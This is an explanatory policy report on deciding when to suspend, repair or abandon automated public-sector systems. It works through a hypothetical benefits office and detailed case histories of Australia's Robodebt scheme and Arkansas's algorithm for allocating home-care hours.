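# Deciding when to withdraw an AI system already in use

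## What it means to withdraw an AI system

Withdrawing an AI system means taking it out of use, for a time or for good, after people have come to rely on it. Public bodies have done this with systems that check welfare claims, set exam grades, allocate home care and rank families by the risk of child neglect. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) counted 61 government systems in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America that authorities had paused or cancelled, some before launch.

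The official who has to decide usually lacks some of the facts. When people complain that a system is harming them, their complaints may be the first sign of a fault that affects thousands of people, or they may be a few hard cases that any process would have got wrong. It can take months to find out which, and the system keeps producing decisions in the meantime. Switching it off also does harm, because claims pile up and people who would have had an answer in days wait for weeks. Often there is no procedure to follow. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) surveyed 28 practitioners about AI projects that their organisations had dropped or continued. Most reported no set process for deciding, though nearly all the dropped projects were still in development.

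In a hypothetical example, a benefits office pays housing support to 10,000 households. It uses software to calculate payments, look for fraud and answer questions from the public.

### How the systems produce an output

The office's payment calculator is a rule-based system. Programmers wrote the conditions, and the software applies them to each record. For example, it stops the payment if a household's savings exceed the limit. The same record always gives the same result, and anyone who can read the rule can see why. Errors occur when a rule misstates the law or a record is wrong, and a misstated rule produces the same error for everyone in the same position.

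Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a largely automated system that penalises jobseekers for missing appointments and other required tasks. Until 2022, officials were legally required to reduce or cancel the payments of people who persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so a decision-maker had to consider the person's circumstances before cancelling payments, but the agencies did not update the software to match. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about federal agencies, found that the resulting cancellations, affecting 964 people, were unlawful.

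The fraud team at the invented office uses a risk score, a number that ranks people or claims by the predicted chance of some outcome. A developer builds the score by fitting a statistical model to past claims that investigators have checked, which gives a weight to each feature, such as a recent move or a gap in income. For a new claim, the model combines the weighted features into a number between 0 and 1. The office picks a threshold, and investigators check every claim that scores above it and withhold payment until they finish.

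Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 claims are fraudulent. At a threshold of 0.7, the system flags 500 claims, of which 120 are fraudulent and 380 are honest. Those 380 are *false positives*, people or cases that the system has wrongly flagged. They make up 76 per cent of all flags but fewer than 4 per cent of honest claimants, so a critic of the score can accurately cite the first figure and a defender the second. Raising the threshold to 0.85 might cut the flags to 200, including 80 frauds. False positives would fall from 380 to 120, but 40 more frauds would go through. The totals at either threshold don't show who the wrongly flagged people are. If most of them belong to one ethnic group, the system could be unfair to that group even though its overall error rate is small.

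The help desk uses a chat assistant built on a large language model, which is a type of general-purpose model. Its developer trained a neural network on a very large body of text. Given a claimant's question and the office's instructions, the network computes which fragments of text are likely to come next, adds one of them, and repeats this until the answer is complete. No line of code contains the savings limit, and the same question can get different answers on different days. Because other customers use the same model for different tasks, such as writing software or summarising contracts, a fault at the help desk is weak evidence about how the model performs elsewhere.

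This report includes rule-based systems such as the payment calculator, though some readers would not call them AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) quotes a broader definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that counts models programmers build by hand. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) also covers both hand-coded rules and machine learning. But the practical reasons for including rule-based systems are stronger. An official who hears that software is wrongly cutting people's income faces the same decision however the software works. Rule-based systems also have the longest records, because courts and inquiries have had years to establish who knew what.

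### What the official can do

The director of the benefits office now receives complaints that the fraud score keeps flagging people who have just left hospital, presumably because illness interrupted their income.

She could order a *repair*, which means changing a system's data, threshold or design while it stays in use. Removing the income-gap feature might take an afternoon. Repair suits a fault that someone can locate, and it can be extensive. Epic rebuilt its sepsis-prediction model, which several hundred US hospitals used, with different inputs and a different target after independent investigations found flaws in it. Repair doesn't address objections to the system's existence. Johnson and colleagues point out that a more accurate surveillance tool may still violate civil rights.

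If she takes the score out of use instead, that is a *withdrawal*. A withdrawal she intends to be temporary, usually while someone investigates, is a *suspension*, and one she intends to be permanent is an *abandonment*. (Researchers often use "abandonment" more broadly, to include projects that never launched, and the EU's AI Act gives "withdrawal" a narrower legal meaning.) The difference is what she intends at the time, which may not be what happens. Chappidi and Singh had to discard many apparent abandonments from their collection because the system had come back, sometimes after a small change and sometimes years later under a new board.

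The Australian jobseeker system shows how piecemeal a suspension can be. The secretary of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused the unlawful payment cancellations on 4 July 2024, after what the Ombudsman called a significant delay. Another 45 people then lost payments automatically under a separate provision, which the secretary did not pause until September. In August 2026 DEWR announced that it intended to restart two paused parts of the system on 26 October, with a staged return to full operation into early 2027. One of the two was the cancellation of payments to people who fail to re-establish contact within four weeks. The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) objected that the department had not shown how it would prevent unlawful decisions, and said that more than 80,000 payments were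 cancelled in a single year before the pause. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reported that the penalties resumed anyway.

The director may also have the option of a *rollback*, which is a return to an earlier version of the system or to the process it replaced. If the hospital complaints began after an update in March, the February version may not have the fault, but she can return to it only if someone kept a copy. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends automatic rollback to the last stable version when a failure meets criteria the agency has set in advance, and human judgement for everything else. A pattern of wrongful fraud flags would almost certainly require human judgement, since the software would be running normally by every technical measure.

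An AI system's *fallback* is the older model or human process that does its work after it is withdrawn. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, sets a demanding test for a human fallback: a trained officer must be able to make the decision manually and explain it to the applicant.

Withdrawing the system does not help the claimant who lost a month's rent last autumn. *Remediation* means finding and correcting the past decisions that a faulty system produced. The Ombudsman's guide lists options including suspending the effect of the decisions, remaking them one at a time, and waiving the consequences for everyone affected. It also advises agencies to settle the remediation plan before a system goes live. An office may be unable to remediate at all if it did not record which claims the score flagged and on what data.

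### Developers and deployers

What the director can switch off depends on whether her office built the system or only uses it. A *developer* is an organisation that builds a system or model, and a *deployer* is one that uses a system in its own work. The office is both for its payment calculator, which it wrote itself. It is only a deployer of the fraud score, which it bought from a consultancy, and of the chat assistant, which it rents from an AI company that runs the model on its own servers.

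As a deployer, the office can stop using the fraud score right away, but it can't withdraw it from other towns' offices, which may have bought the same product with the same fault. Johnson and colleagues recount that when Palo Alto dropped its contract with PredPol, which sold software that predicts where crime will happen, the company still had contracts with dozens of other US cities. A developer's decision can affect many deployers at once. In 2020, in response to a joint investigation by Canada's privacy authorities, Clearview AI told them it would stop offering its facial recognition service in the country, which ended access for all its Canadian customers.

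A developer's control over a system depends on how the developer supplies it. If the developer hosts the software and runs the same code for every customer, it can change or cut off the chat assistant without asking the office that uses it. This is why the Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to understand automatic model updates and any option to disable them. If the customer holds its own copy, the developer may have no way to shut it off. An agency that uses an external provider is still responsible for the system, and the Ombudsman's guide states that the agency must still manage the same risks, as well as the contract.

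### Why stopping is harder than never starting

If the office had rejected the fraud score before launch, no claimant would have noticed. Two years later, other parts of its work depend on the score. For example, the payment run releases money only for claims that the score has cleared, so switching off the score without a substitute would stop every payment, including those for honest claims. Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than systems embedded in a bureaucracy. When courts ruled against software that assessed people for care, officials scrambled to build a new process and train human assessors.

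Staff will also have moved, and a fallback plan is of little use without people to carry it out. An office may have cut its fraud investigators from twenty to six, on the reasoning that they could use the score to decide where to look. The US National Eating Disorders Association dismissed its helpline staff shortly before activists reported that its chatbot, Tessa, was giving users harmful advice.

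Past decisions also stand unless someone reopens them. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues examined where a system had been in use, nobody reopened them. Employers did not review rejected résumés, and agencies did not reopen closed child-welfare investigations. A director who withdraws a score may fear, with some reason, that this concedes thousands of claims against her own office.

By then she has probably defended the system, too. When a user described what Tessa had told her, the charity's vice-president of communications publicly accused her of lying, then deleted and retracted the comment. The charity could back down quickly, but a department that has vouched for a system before parliament or in court has much more to retract. Redden and colleagues conclude that challenging a system already in place takes a lot of work and resources, and most of that work falls on people outside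 the organisation.

Withdrawal is not always right. Chappidi and Singh treat abandonment as neither good nor bad in itself, because a well-designed system can bring benefits that its users lose when it is withdrawn. In the invented office, the score does find 120 frauds, and the investigators who worked without it made mistakes that perhaps nobody counted. But the office bears much of the burden of stopping, in overtime and embarrassment, while the burden of continuing falls on the 380 wrongly flagged households, who have no say in the decision. The office also created some of the burden of stopping when it chose to let the investigators go.

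### The cases and the questions

This report tests these ideas against seven cases: Australia's Robodebt scheme; home-care hours in Arkansas; England's 2020 exam grades; child-welfare scores in Illinois, Oregon and Pittsburgh; Sweden's benefit-fraud model; Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot; and two US government orders of 2026 against Claude, Anthropic's family of general-purpose models. The cases are well documented, and they differ in what prompted the decision and who had the authority to make it. For example, a court struck down the Arkansas system, whereas Oregon's human services department dropped its tool soon after a critical news story. In at least one case, people still dispute whether the system should have been withdrawn.

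The seven histories were chosen for their records, so they probably overstate how often public harm ends a system. Systems that hurt people and end in a public fight are well documented, while an agency that quietly lets a contract lapse leaves almost no record. Chappidi and Singh found ethical concerns behind 81 of 91 abandonments in a public database of AI incidents, but behind only 3 of the 17 cases that practitioners described to them, where money, staffing and technical trouble mattered more.

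Each history covers the same four questions. The first is what the people in charge knew and when they knew it. Complaints at the front desk, a worried memo from an analyst and a finding on the director's desk are different levels of knowledge, and they can be months apart. Redden and colleagues similarly urge agencies to ask how long a cancelled system stayed in place after people raised concerns. The second question is what *trigger*, meaning the event or measured value that prompts a withdrawal, set off the decision. The trigger may differ from the best evidence of harm. For example, a director can hold a damning audit for a year and act only when a newspaper calls. The third question is who decided, and whether that person could have acted sooner. The fourth is what replaced the system. If the benefits office drops its score and the investigators go back to choosing claims on instinct,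 honest claimants may fare no better, and the office can't find out unless someone records whom the investigators choose.

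## Australia's Robodebt scheme, 2015 to 2019

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated system that the Australian government used to reclaim welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, built and operated it. A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for the law on benefits, and its lawyers advised in 2014 that the method did not fit that law. The government still used it until November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, later worked out who had known what.

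### How the calculation worked

A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only the totals that employers had reported for a year or a period of employment. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the software took a person's annual employment income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, a method known as income averaging. It then compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, Human Services inferred that the person had under-reported their income and asked them to prove otherwise. Anyone who failed to do so received a demand for repayment.

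A woman might earn A$1,000 a fortnight in a warehouse for the 13 fortnights from July to December, then lose the job. From January to June she draws benefits and correctly reports no income. Averaging spreads her $13,000 over all 26 fortnights of the tax year, giving $500 for each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Under a simplified benefit rule, she loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar of income above $100 a fortnight. On $500 she would lose $200, so the system calculates an overpayment of 13 × $200 = $2,600. A 10 per cent penalty, which the scheme could add automatically, brings the bill to $2,860, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income from July to December, but she isn't claiming benefits then, so the two errors don't cancel out.

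Someone with the same pay all year would have got the right answer. The warehouse worker might have too, if her employer had recorded the exact dates of her job, because the software often averaged pay over the dates the employer gave. But those dates were not always accurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

Compliance officers had used averaging before Robodebt, but seldom, and usually when the person agreed that it matched their real earnings. They also examined the file and could ask employers for records. Robodebt moved that work to recipients, who might have to find payslips from five years earlier. The scheme's first version covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years. According to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*, Human Services could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases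 a year by hand, about a tenth of what the plan required. The scheme could not have run at that scale without averaging as the default.

### What officials knew before the launch

The 2014 legal advice went to the Social Services officials who had asked for it. It warned that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", according to a government summary of the Royal Commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. LSJ, a legal journal, reports that the inquiry found no evidence that Social Services passed the advice to Human Services at the time. But Human Services' own analysis that year showed that more than 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount an officer reached by hand.

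In January 2015 Social Services sent its objections to Human Services. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for payment integrity at Human Services, read them and then removed the references to averaging and to any need for new legislation from the draft brief for the minister. Social Services had the point about legislation restored, and the brief that Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed in February stated that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee on 25 March again omitted averaging and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed". The ministers approved it.

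The Royal Commission attributed this to pressure for budget savings. Morrison had made clear that he wanted them, and officials felt they had to get the measure through. Neither department resolved the legal problem before the launch.

A pilot in May and June 2015 should have given officials another reason to stop. Human Services tried the process on 2,600 people, and about 60 per cent did not respond. At full scale, people who did not respond would receive debts based on averaging, which would probably be wrong. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, but an internal email recorded Withnell's advice that it would not go to her. The inquiry could not establish whether she learned of the results another way. A manual version of the scheme started on 1 July 2015, and the online system followed a year later.

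### The warnings of 2017

By the end of 2016 the complaints were public. The Ombudsman's office told the Parliament of Australia that it had received 331 in five months. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised problems with her managers in early 2016 and wrote directly to Campbell in January 2017.

Human Services paused the online system that month. From February to August it also suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but had not finished their review, and it added a manual check before raising any averaged debt. The department then improved the letters and the website but left averaging in place, so the repair could not fix the legal fault. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point.

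Human Services had never obtained legal advice on averaging as the scheme used it. Its acting secretary asked for some on 6 January 2017. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reported that Mark Gladman, one of the department's lawyers, told a colleague that the arguments in favour were "weak" and urged her to consult the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own legal practice. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had work on the advice stopped because she was concerned that the Ombudsman might discover the scheme was unlawful.

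Two months later, on 8 March 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions when people challenge them, ruled that averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence of a debt. A summary reached Human Services' national manager of appeals and, by 18 May, its chief counsel, Annette Musolino. The department did not appeal, which the manager later accepted was an admission that the decision was correct. But the ruling settled only one person's debt, and the department kept raising other debts the same way. The tribunal did not routinely publish decisions at this level, so other recipients had little chance of learning about the ruling.

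When Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, criticised the system in another decision, the new secretary of Human Services, Renée Leon, asked Musolino in March 2018 whether the department had made an error. Musolino told her it had not.

The Ombudsman, meanwhile, had asked both departments for their legal advice. Social Services at first withheld the adverse 2014 opinion. On 1 March 2017, before the Ombudsman reported, the department sent that opinion along with a new one, by one of the same lawyers, that defended averaging as a last resort. A covering explanation gave the Ombudsman's office a reason to discount the 2014 advice by falsely claiming that Human Services had since adjusted the process to meet the earlier concerns.

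The resulting report was mild. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, criticised the system's usability and transparency in *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017), and the department accepted all eight of his recommendations. His report also called the debts accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time", as quoted in Computerworld's *Ombudsman*. The warehouse worker's $2,600 debt would count as accurate by that standard, because the sum is correct for the information used, even though that information is inadequate. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports that the Royal Commission also faulted the Ombudsman's office, finding that it should have seriously considered taking outside legal advice or formally recommended that Human Services do so.

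### How the scheme ended

Some officials at Social Services kept asking whether averaging was lawful, and in July 2018 the department asked Clayton Utz, a private law firm. The firm sent a draft answer on 14 August. Staff agreed that the minister should be briefed on it, but nobody sent a briefing, and the department paid the firm's invoice without asking for a final version. Campbell had by then become secretary of Social Services. She said she learned of the advice only in November 2019, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*.

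On 4 February 2019, a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Human Services recalculated the debt five days later. The Royal Commission found that the department's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging.

It also kept the question of legality out of the Ombudsman's follow-up report. The draft had a section on legality, which the Ombudsman removed after Leon wrote to him in March that the legal position was "not uncertain". On 27 March, Leon received draft advice from the Australian Government Solicitor that Masterton had good prospects of winning, but she did not correct what she had told the Ombudsman. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) published the report on 3 April and described "significant progress" on the earlier recommendations.

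The draft advice recommended seeking an opinion from senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser after the Attorney-General. Human Services took five months to send the request. The Solicitor-General's opinion, that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law, reached Leon on 24 September 2019. The department's minister, Stuart Robert, learned of it on 29 October, and Social Services received it on 7 November. Another barrister had advised that the Commonwealth had no properly arguable defence against Deanna Amato, a second recipient who had sued in June. On 19 November Robert announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. The Federal Court ruled for Amato later that month, with the Commonwealth no longer contesting the point.

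Leon and Robert disagree about who decided to end averaging. Leon told the inquiry that she had to end it herself because the government was slow to decide, as InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023) reported. Robert's diary records that he instructed her on 8 November to stop. Leon also recalled that when she proposed an apology, he replied, "We will double down." He denied saying this. The Royal Commission thought he probably had, but took the phrase to mean that the government would look for other ways to recover debts.

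What triggered the scheme's withdrawal is clearer than who decided on it. Officials sought the Solicitor-General's opinion because Masterton had sued, after leaving earlier warnings unanswered for years. By July 2017 Alan Tudge, then the minister for Human Services, knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor, but he did not order a review of whether it should continue.

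### Refunds and compensation

The government closed the scheme altogether on 30 June 2020. It reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under $2,000 each, and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion.

Cancelling the debts as a group made it practical to remedy so many of them, because the department only had to identify which ones had used averaging. Recalculating each debt would have required fortnightly pay records from years earlier, and the scheme had relied on averaging because the department did not have them. Some people presumably kept money that an investigator could have shown they owed. That seems acceptable, since the government had raised the debts unlawfully and could not easily tell who actually owed money.

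Compensation took much longer. Lawyers filed a class action on the day of Robert's announcement, and the government settled it a year later, on the day set for trial. That settlement paid out about $112 million in 2022, according to *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page from Services Australia, the agency that succeeded Human Services. The recipients' lawyers appealed in September 2024. Further evidence had led the applicants to consider the first settlement unfair, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025).

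In 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, as part of a $548.5 million package. The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will receive an average of $3,800 each, and the scheme's total cost to the government has passed $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026).

### The reasons for continuing

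Robodebt's original purpose was to save money, but the expected savings were never realistic. Human Services assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches in old tax data were debts, although a mismatch is not necessarily an overpayment. Officers had also already reviewed about 20,000 files for each of those years, probably including most of the large debts. The online process failed too, so the department had to hire short-term and agency staff to handle enquiries. The Royal Commission found that officials had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, and that it became apparent that the scheme would never produce the savings.

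Officials also defended averaging as a long-standing practice that they used only as a last resort, but they used it in between 52 and 66 per cent of debts from the 2017–18 to 2019–20 financial years. Using it rarely would not have made it lawful, because an average doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, even if the department has tried hard to find out.

The department said that about 80 per cent of people who received a first letter in late 2016 turned out to have a debt, which suggested that the system was accurate. Critics called the other 20 per cent an error rate. The figure supports neither claim. A first letter only asked about a mismatch, so a case that ended without a debt was not necessarily an error. And because the system raised a debt against people who didn't answer, many of the 80 per cent may have owed nothing.

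The Ombudsman's 2017 report became the standard defence of the scheme. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reported that an official confirmed to the inquiry that the department pointed to it in response to bad press. The Ombudsman had relied heavily on a letter in which the secretary of Social Services, Finn Pratt, stated that the system met legal requirements. Pratt had not checked, and did not know that his department held advice to the contrary. The departments were citing an independent body for an assurance that had come from one of them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was still misreading the report in 2026, when it wrote that the Ombudsman had determined that the system complied with legislation.

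Ministers also cited their duty to Cabinet. Tudge believed that Cabinet's decision bound him to continue the scheme, and Robert said that Cabinet solidarity required him to defend it in public. The Royal Commission accepted that ministers must support Cabinet decisions, but it did not accept that this prevented Tudge from investigating the scheme or excused Robert for citing figures he knew could not be right. Cabinet had never been told about the use of income averaging when it made the decision.

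### Why nobody had to stop it

By May 2017 senior people in both departments had seen legal advice or a tribunal ruling against averaging. Their clearest duties were to inform others. Lawyers had to advise their executives, officials had to answer the Ombudsman truthfully, and Human Services had to share the Solicitor-General's opinion with Social Services. No rule required a specific person to switch the system off on learning that it was probably unlawful.

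A good objection is that everyone who knew of the scheme's legal problems already had a duty to act. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, argues that public servants must always act within the law and clearly advise ministers against breaking it. But this duty was general and had no deadline, and each person could treat stopping the scheme as someone else's job. One official told the inquiry that his role was "delivering a function in accordance with the government's policy".

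The later findings against individuals also concern what officials told other people or failed to tell them, and none was made simply because an official left the system on. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either for prosecution, because key admissions they made to its investigators are inadmissible in a criminal trial. It cleared Campbell, Morrison, Musolino and Catherine Halbert, another Social Services official, of corrupt conduct. Leon was separately found in 2024 to have breached the Public Service Act 13 times, including by misrepresenting legal advice and delaying advice to the minister.

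The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, and most of those relevant to withdrawing a system would make warnings harder to hide or overlook. It recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not, that proposals to Cabinet state whether they need a change in the law, and that significant tribunal decisions reach senior officials. It also proposed a body that could audit automated decisions. With those rules in place, the 2014 advice would probably have reached Cabinet, and the Clayton Utz draft would have been much harder to ignore. But no recommendation would require an official who receives such advice to suspend the system while someone resolves the question.

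## Home-care hours set by algorithm in Arkansas, 2016 to 2018

A judge in Arkansas ordered officials to stop using an automated system that decided how many hours of help disabled people received at home. The officials replied that they had no other lawful way to set the hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services used the system in ARChoices, a programme within Medicaid, the health insurance for people on low incomes that the US federal government and the states fund jointly. ARChoices served about 8,800 people with disabilities severe enough to qualify them for a nursing home, and paid carers to help them wash, dress, eat and move about.

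### From nurses to groups

For about seventeen years, a nurse from the department assessed each person and decided how many hours of care they needed. The limit was 56 hours a week for younger adults and about 48 for people over 65. In 2013 the department gave its nurses a long questionnaire called ArPath to use in assessments, but the nurses still chose the hours.

That ended in January 2016. *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Kemp, 2017), the first of three state supreme court rulings in the dispute, describes the new method. Software used the answers to 286 questions to sort each person into one of 23 Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs. Each group had a fixed allowance, from 6 to 81 hours a week. A nurse who thought the allowance was too low could not move the person to another group.

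InterRAI, a non-profit network of health researchers, designed the algorithm, and the Center for Information Management, a company, supplied the software. The department itself set the hours for each group. According to *ARChoices*, a briefing by Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers sued the state, the department later admitted in court papers that it had lost the data behind those hours.

The algorithm worked like a flowchart. Lecher (2018) reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* that only about 60 of the questionnaire's items affected the result. For some people, scoring 3 instead of 4 on one of a handful of items meant losing dozens of hours of care a month. On the scale for daily activities, 3 means limited assistance and 4 means extensive assistance, and a nurse watching someone move from a wheelchair to a toilet might reasonably choose either. A nurse who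 was free to set the hours could have chosen a number in between. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who heads interRAI, accepted that such systems always have problem cases at the margin.

Seven recipients who sued in 2017 gave the court these figures for their weekly hours:

| Recipient | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley Ledgerwood | 56 | 32 | 43% |
| Louella Jones | 40 | 19 | 53% |
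| Peggy Sanders | 48 | 21 | 56% |
| Marcus Strope | 56 | about 32 | 43% |
| Winnie Winston | 44 | 22 | 50% |
| Dana Wolf | 56 | 37 | 34% |
| Michael Yarra | 42 | 33 | 21% |

Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, testified that she had gone without food because she could not prepare it, and had sat in soiled clothing.

These seven were not typical, because among people the department had reassessed by May 2016, hours fell for 47 per cent, rose for 43 per cent and stayed the same for the rest, as Davis reported in *Judge* (2018), citing Legal Aid. The department published nothing on the size of the changes, so these percentages do not show whether the gains balanced the losses. The most disabled people probably did worst. By November 2016, one person had qualified for 81 hours, 158 people had qualified for 46, and everyone else assessed had received 37 or fewer. Anyone in this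 last group who had previously received 56 hours lost at least a third of their care.

### The faults that came out in court

Legal Aid first sued in federal court in 2016, on behalf of Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs, who was 90. That July, Marshall (2016) barred the department from cutting Jacobs's hours before the trial in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, but declined to stop the assessment tool or the programme.

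At the trial in October, Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer, asked Fries to work out by hand which group Jacobs belonged in. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the software had been using the wrong calculation and that the department would restore Jacobs's hours. The company had installed a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes. Fries later reported to the state that the omission had hurt about 19 per cent of recipients. He would not call it an error, because New York used the same version and he thought the choice between the two versions was marginal.

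The second fault was that the company had miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, in most cases lowering their hours. The company's president called this "an error on our part". Recipients' advocates learned of both faults only through litigation, according to The Markup (2020).

The department would have struggled to find them itself. Craig Cloud, who ran the division in charge of ARChoices, and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of no one in the department who could explain it. Nurses told recipients that the computer had made the decision.

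Appeals did not expose the faults either. A legislator told a hearing that only 9 of 281 appeals had succeeded over two years, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. A disability lawyer told the same hearing that people could win only by showing that the department's letter was inadequate or that a nurse had recorded their answers wrongly. Doctors' testimony that a patient would probably die without more care was not enough. An appeal could therefore correct the answers entered into the software but not the hours it calculated from accurate answers, so the low success rate is not evidence that the allocations were right.

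On 1 November 2016 the federal court ruled for Jacobs in *Jacobs v. Gillespie* because the department had not properly explained why it was cutting her hours. The court rejected a second claim, that the department lacked ascertainable standards for its decisions. The department rewrote its letters and kept the algorithm. Tammy Dobbs, another recipient with cerebral palsy, had gone from 56 hours to 32. She got her hours back after the judgment, then lost them again once the new letters were ready.

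### A case about public notice

The lawsuit that stopped the algorithm was filed in state court on 26 January 2017 and concerned a different kind of notice. Arkansas's Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to announce a new rule at least 30 days in advance and describe its substance or the issues involved. The rule is invalid if the agency does not substantially comply.

The Arkansas Department of Human Services had issued a 242-page packet in August 2015 containing a proposed rule that mentioned RUGs. But the notice introducing the packet described only the merger of two older programmes into ARChoices and a pay rise for carers. The department's *Financial Impact Statement* gave the same two purposes. In December the department wrote to recipients that they would "continue to receive the same services".

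Judge Wendell Griffen of the Pulaski County Circuit Court issued a temporary order on 7 February 2017 barring the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs under RUGs or reducing their hours. Everyone else remained under the algorithm. The state supreme court unanimously upheld the order on 9 November. It held that the plaintiffs would probably win on the question of notice, and that without the order they would suffer harm that money could not repair.

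In his final ruling, on 14 May 2018, Griffen found that the department had not given adequate public notice of the change in method, so it could not use RUGs for anyone "unless or until" it had properly adopted the rule. No court in either case ruled that the algorithm was inaccurate, and the legal grounds did not include the coding faults. This probably made the case easier to win, since nobody had to prove how many hours each person should have received. It also meant that the department could bring back the same algorithm by giving proper notice.

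To move faster, the department used an emergency rule. State law lets an agency skip advance notice when there is "imminent peril" to public health, safety or welfare, or when it must comply with federal law. A legislative committee approved the rule, which contained the same method, on 17 May, and it took effect the next day. Griffen suspended it on 21 May. Two days later he found the department in contempt of court and called the emergency "manufactured", as Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. Rose Naff, the official who signed the rule's justification, testified that she knew of no facts showing a peril to the public.

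The supreme court reversed the contempt finding in April 2019, by five votes to two. In *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (Kemp and Womack, 2019), the majority reasoned that Griffen's order required only that the department adopt the rule properly, and that the emergency procedure was a proper one. Chief Justice John Dan Kemp, dissenting, thought the issue was whether the department should have used that procedure at all. The dissent seems closer to what Griffen meant, but the majority had a point that his order didn't rule out the emergency procedure. He could have ruled it out by specifying 30 days' notice and a period for public comment.

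A week earlier, the supreme court had dismissed the department's appeal against the injunction itself. Womack (2019) found nothing left to decide in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, because a new rule was in force and the injunction had ended. The court never finally decided whether the 2015 notice was adequate.

### Whether the state had an alternative

The department said the algorithm was more objective than its nurses, whose decisions it said were open to favouritism. Nurses with that much freedom very likely did treat similar people differently, although recipients objected that the state had shown no evidence of bias. But the algorithm still depended on nurses' scores. De Liban said he had found very different scores for the same people when their condition had not changed. Fries said studies suggest this is rare.

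The department could have achieved consistency without sudden cuts. Fries had advised it to let existing recipients keep their hours or to adjust them gradually, and to give staff some discretion to change the results. He said officials ignored his advice, and he called what they did "really stupid".

The Arkansas Department of Human Services also argued that it could not lawfully allocate care without RUGs. Before the final ruling, it had warned that striking down the rule would end all ARChoices services, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Advocates in Arkansas at odds over Medicaid suit*. Legal Aid answered that nurses could go back to deciding the hours, but the department maintained that federal officials had approved ARChoices on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. The approval was a waiver, which exempts a state programme from some of Medicaid's usual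 rules, and the waivers for the two older programmes had expired.

When the department made this argument in May 2018, it had not checked it with federal officials. Mark White, a deputy director of the division that ran ARChoices, testified that he was unaware of any request to them for a different method, or of any wording that explicitly barred nurses from setting hours. The department then asked. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that George Failla, an official at the federal Medicaid agency, replied on 12 June that the agency had approved no alternative and would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". De Liban objected that Failla was answering a short and slanted letter, and that before 2016 nurses had used their discretion alongside an electronic questionnaire. That was true, but the federal government paid about 70 per cent of the programme's costs,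 so the department could hardly ignore a written refusal.

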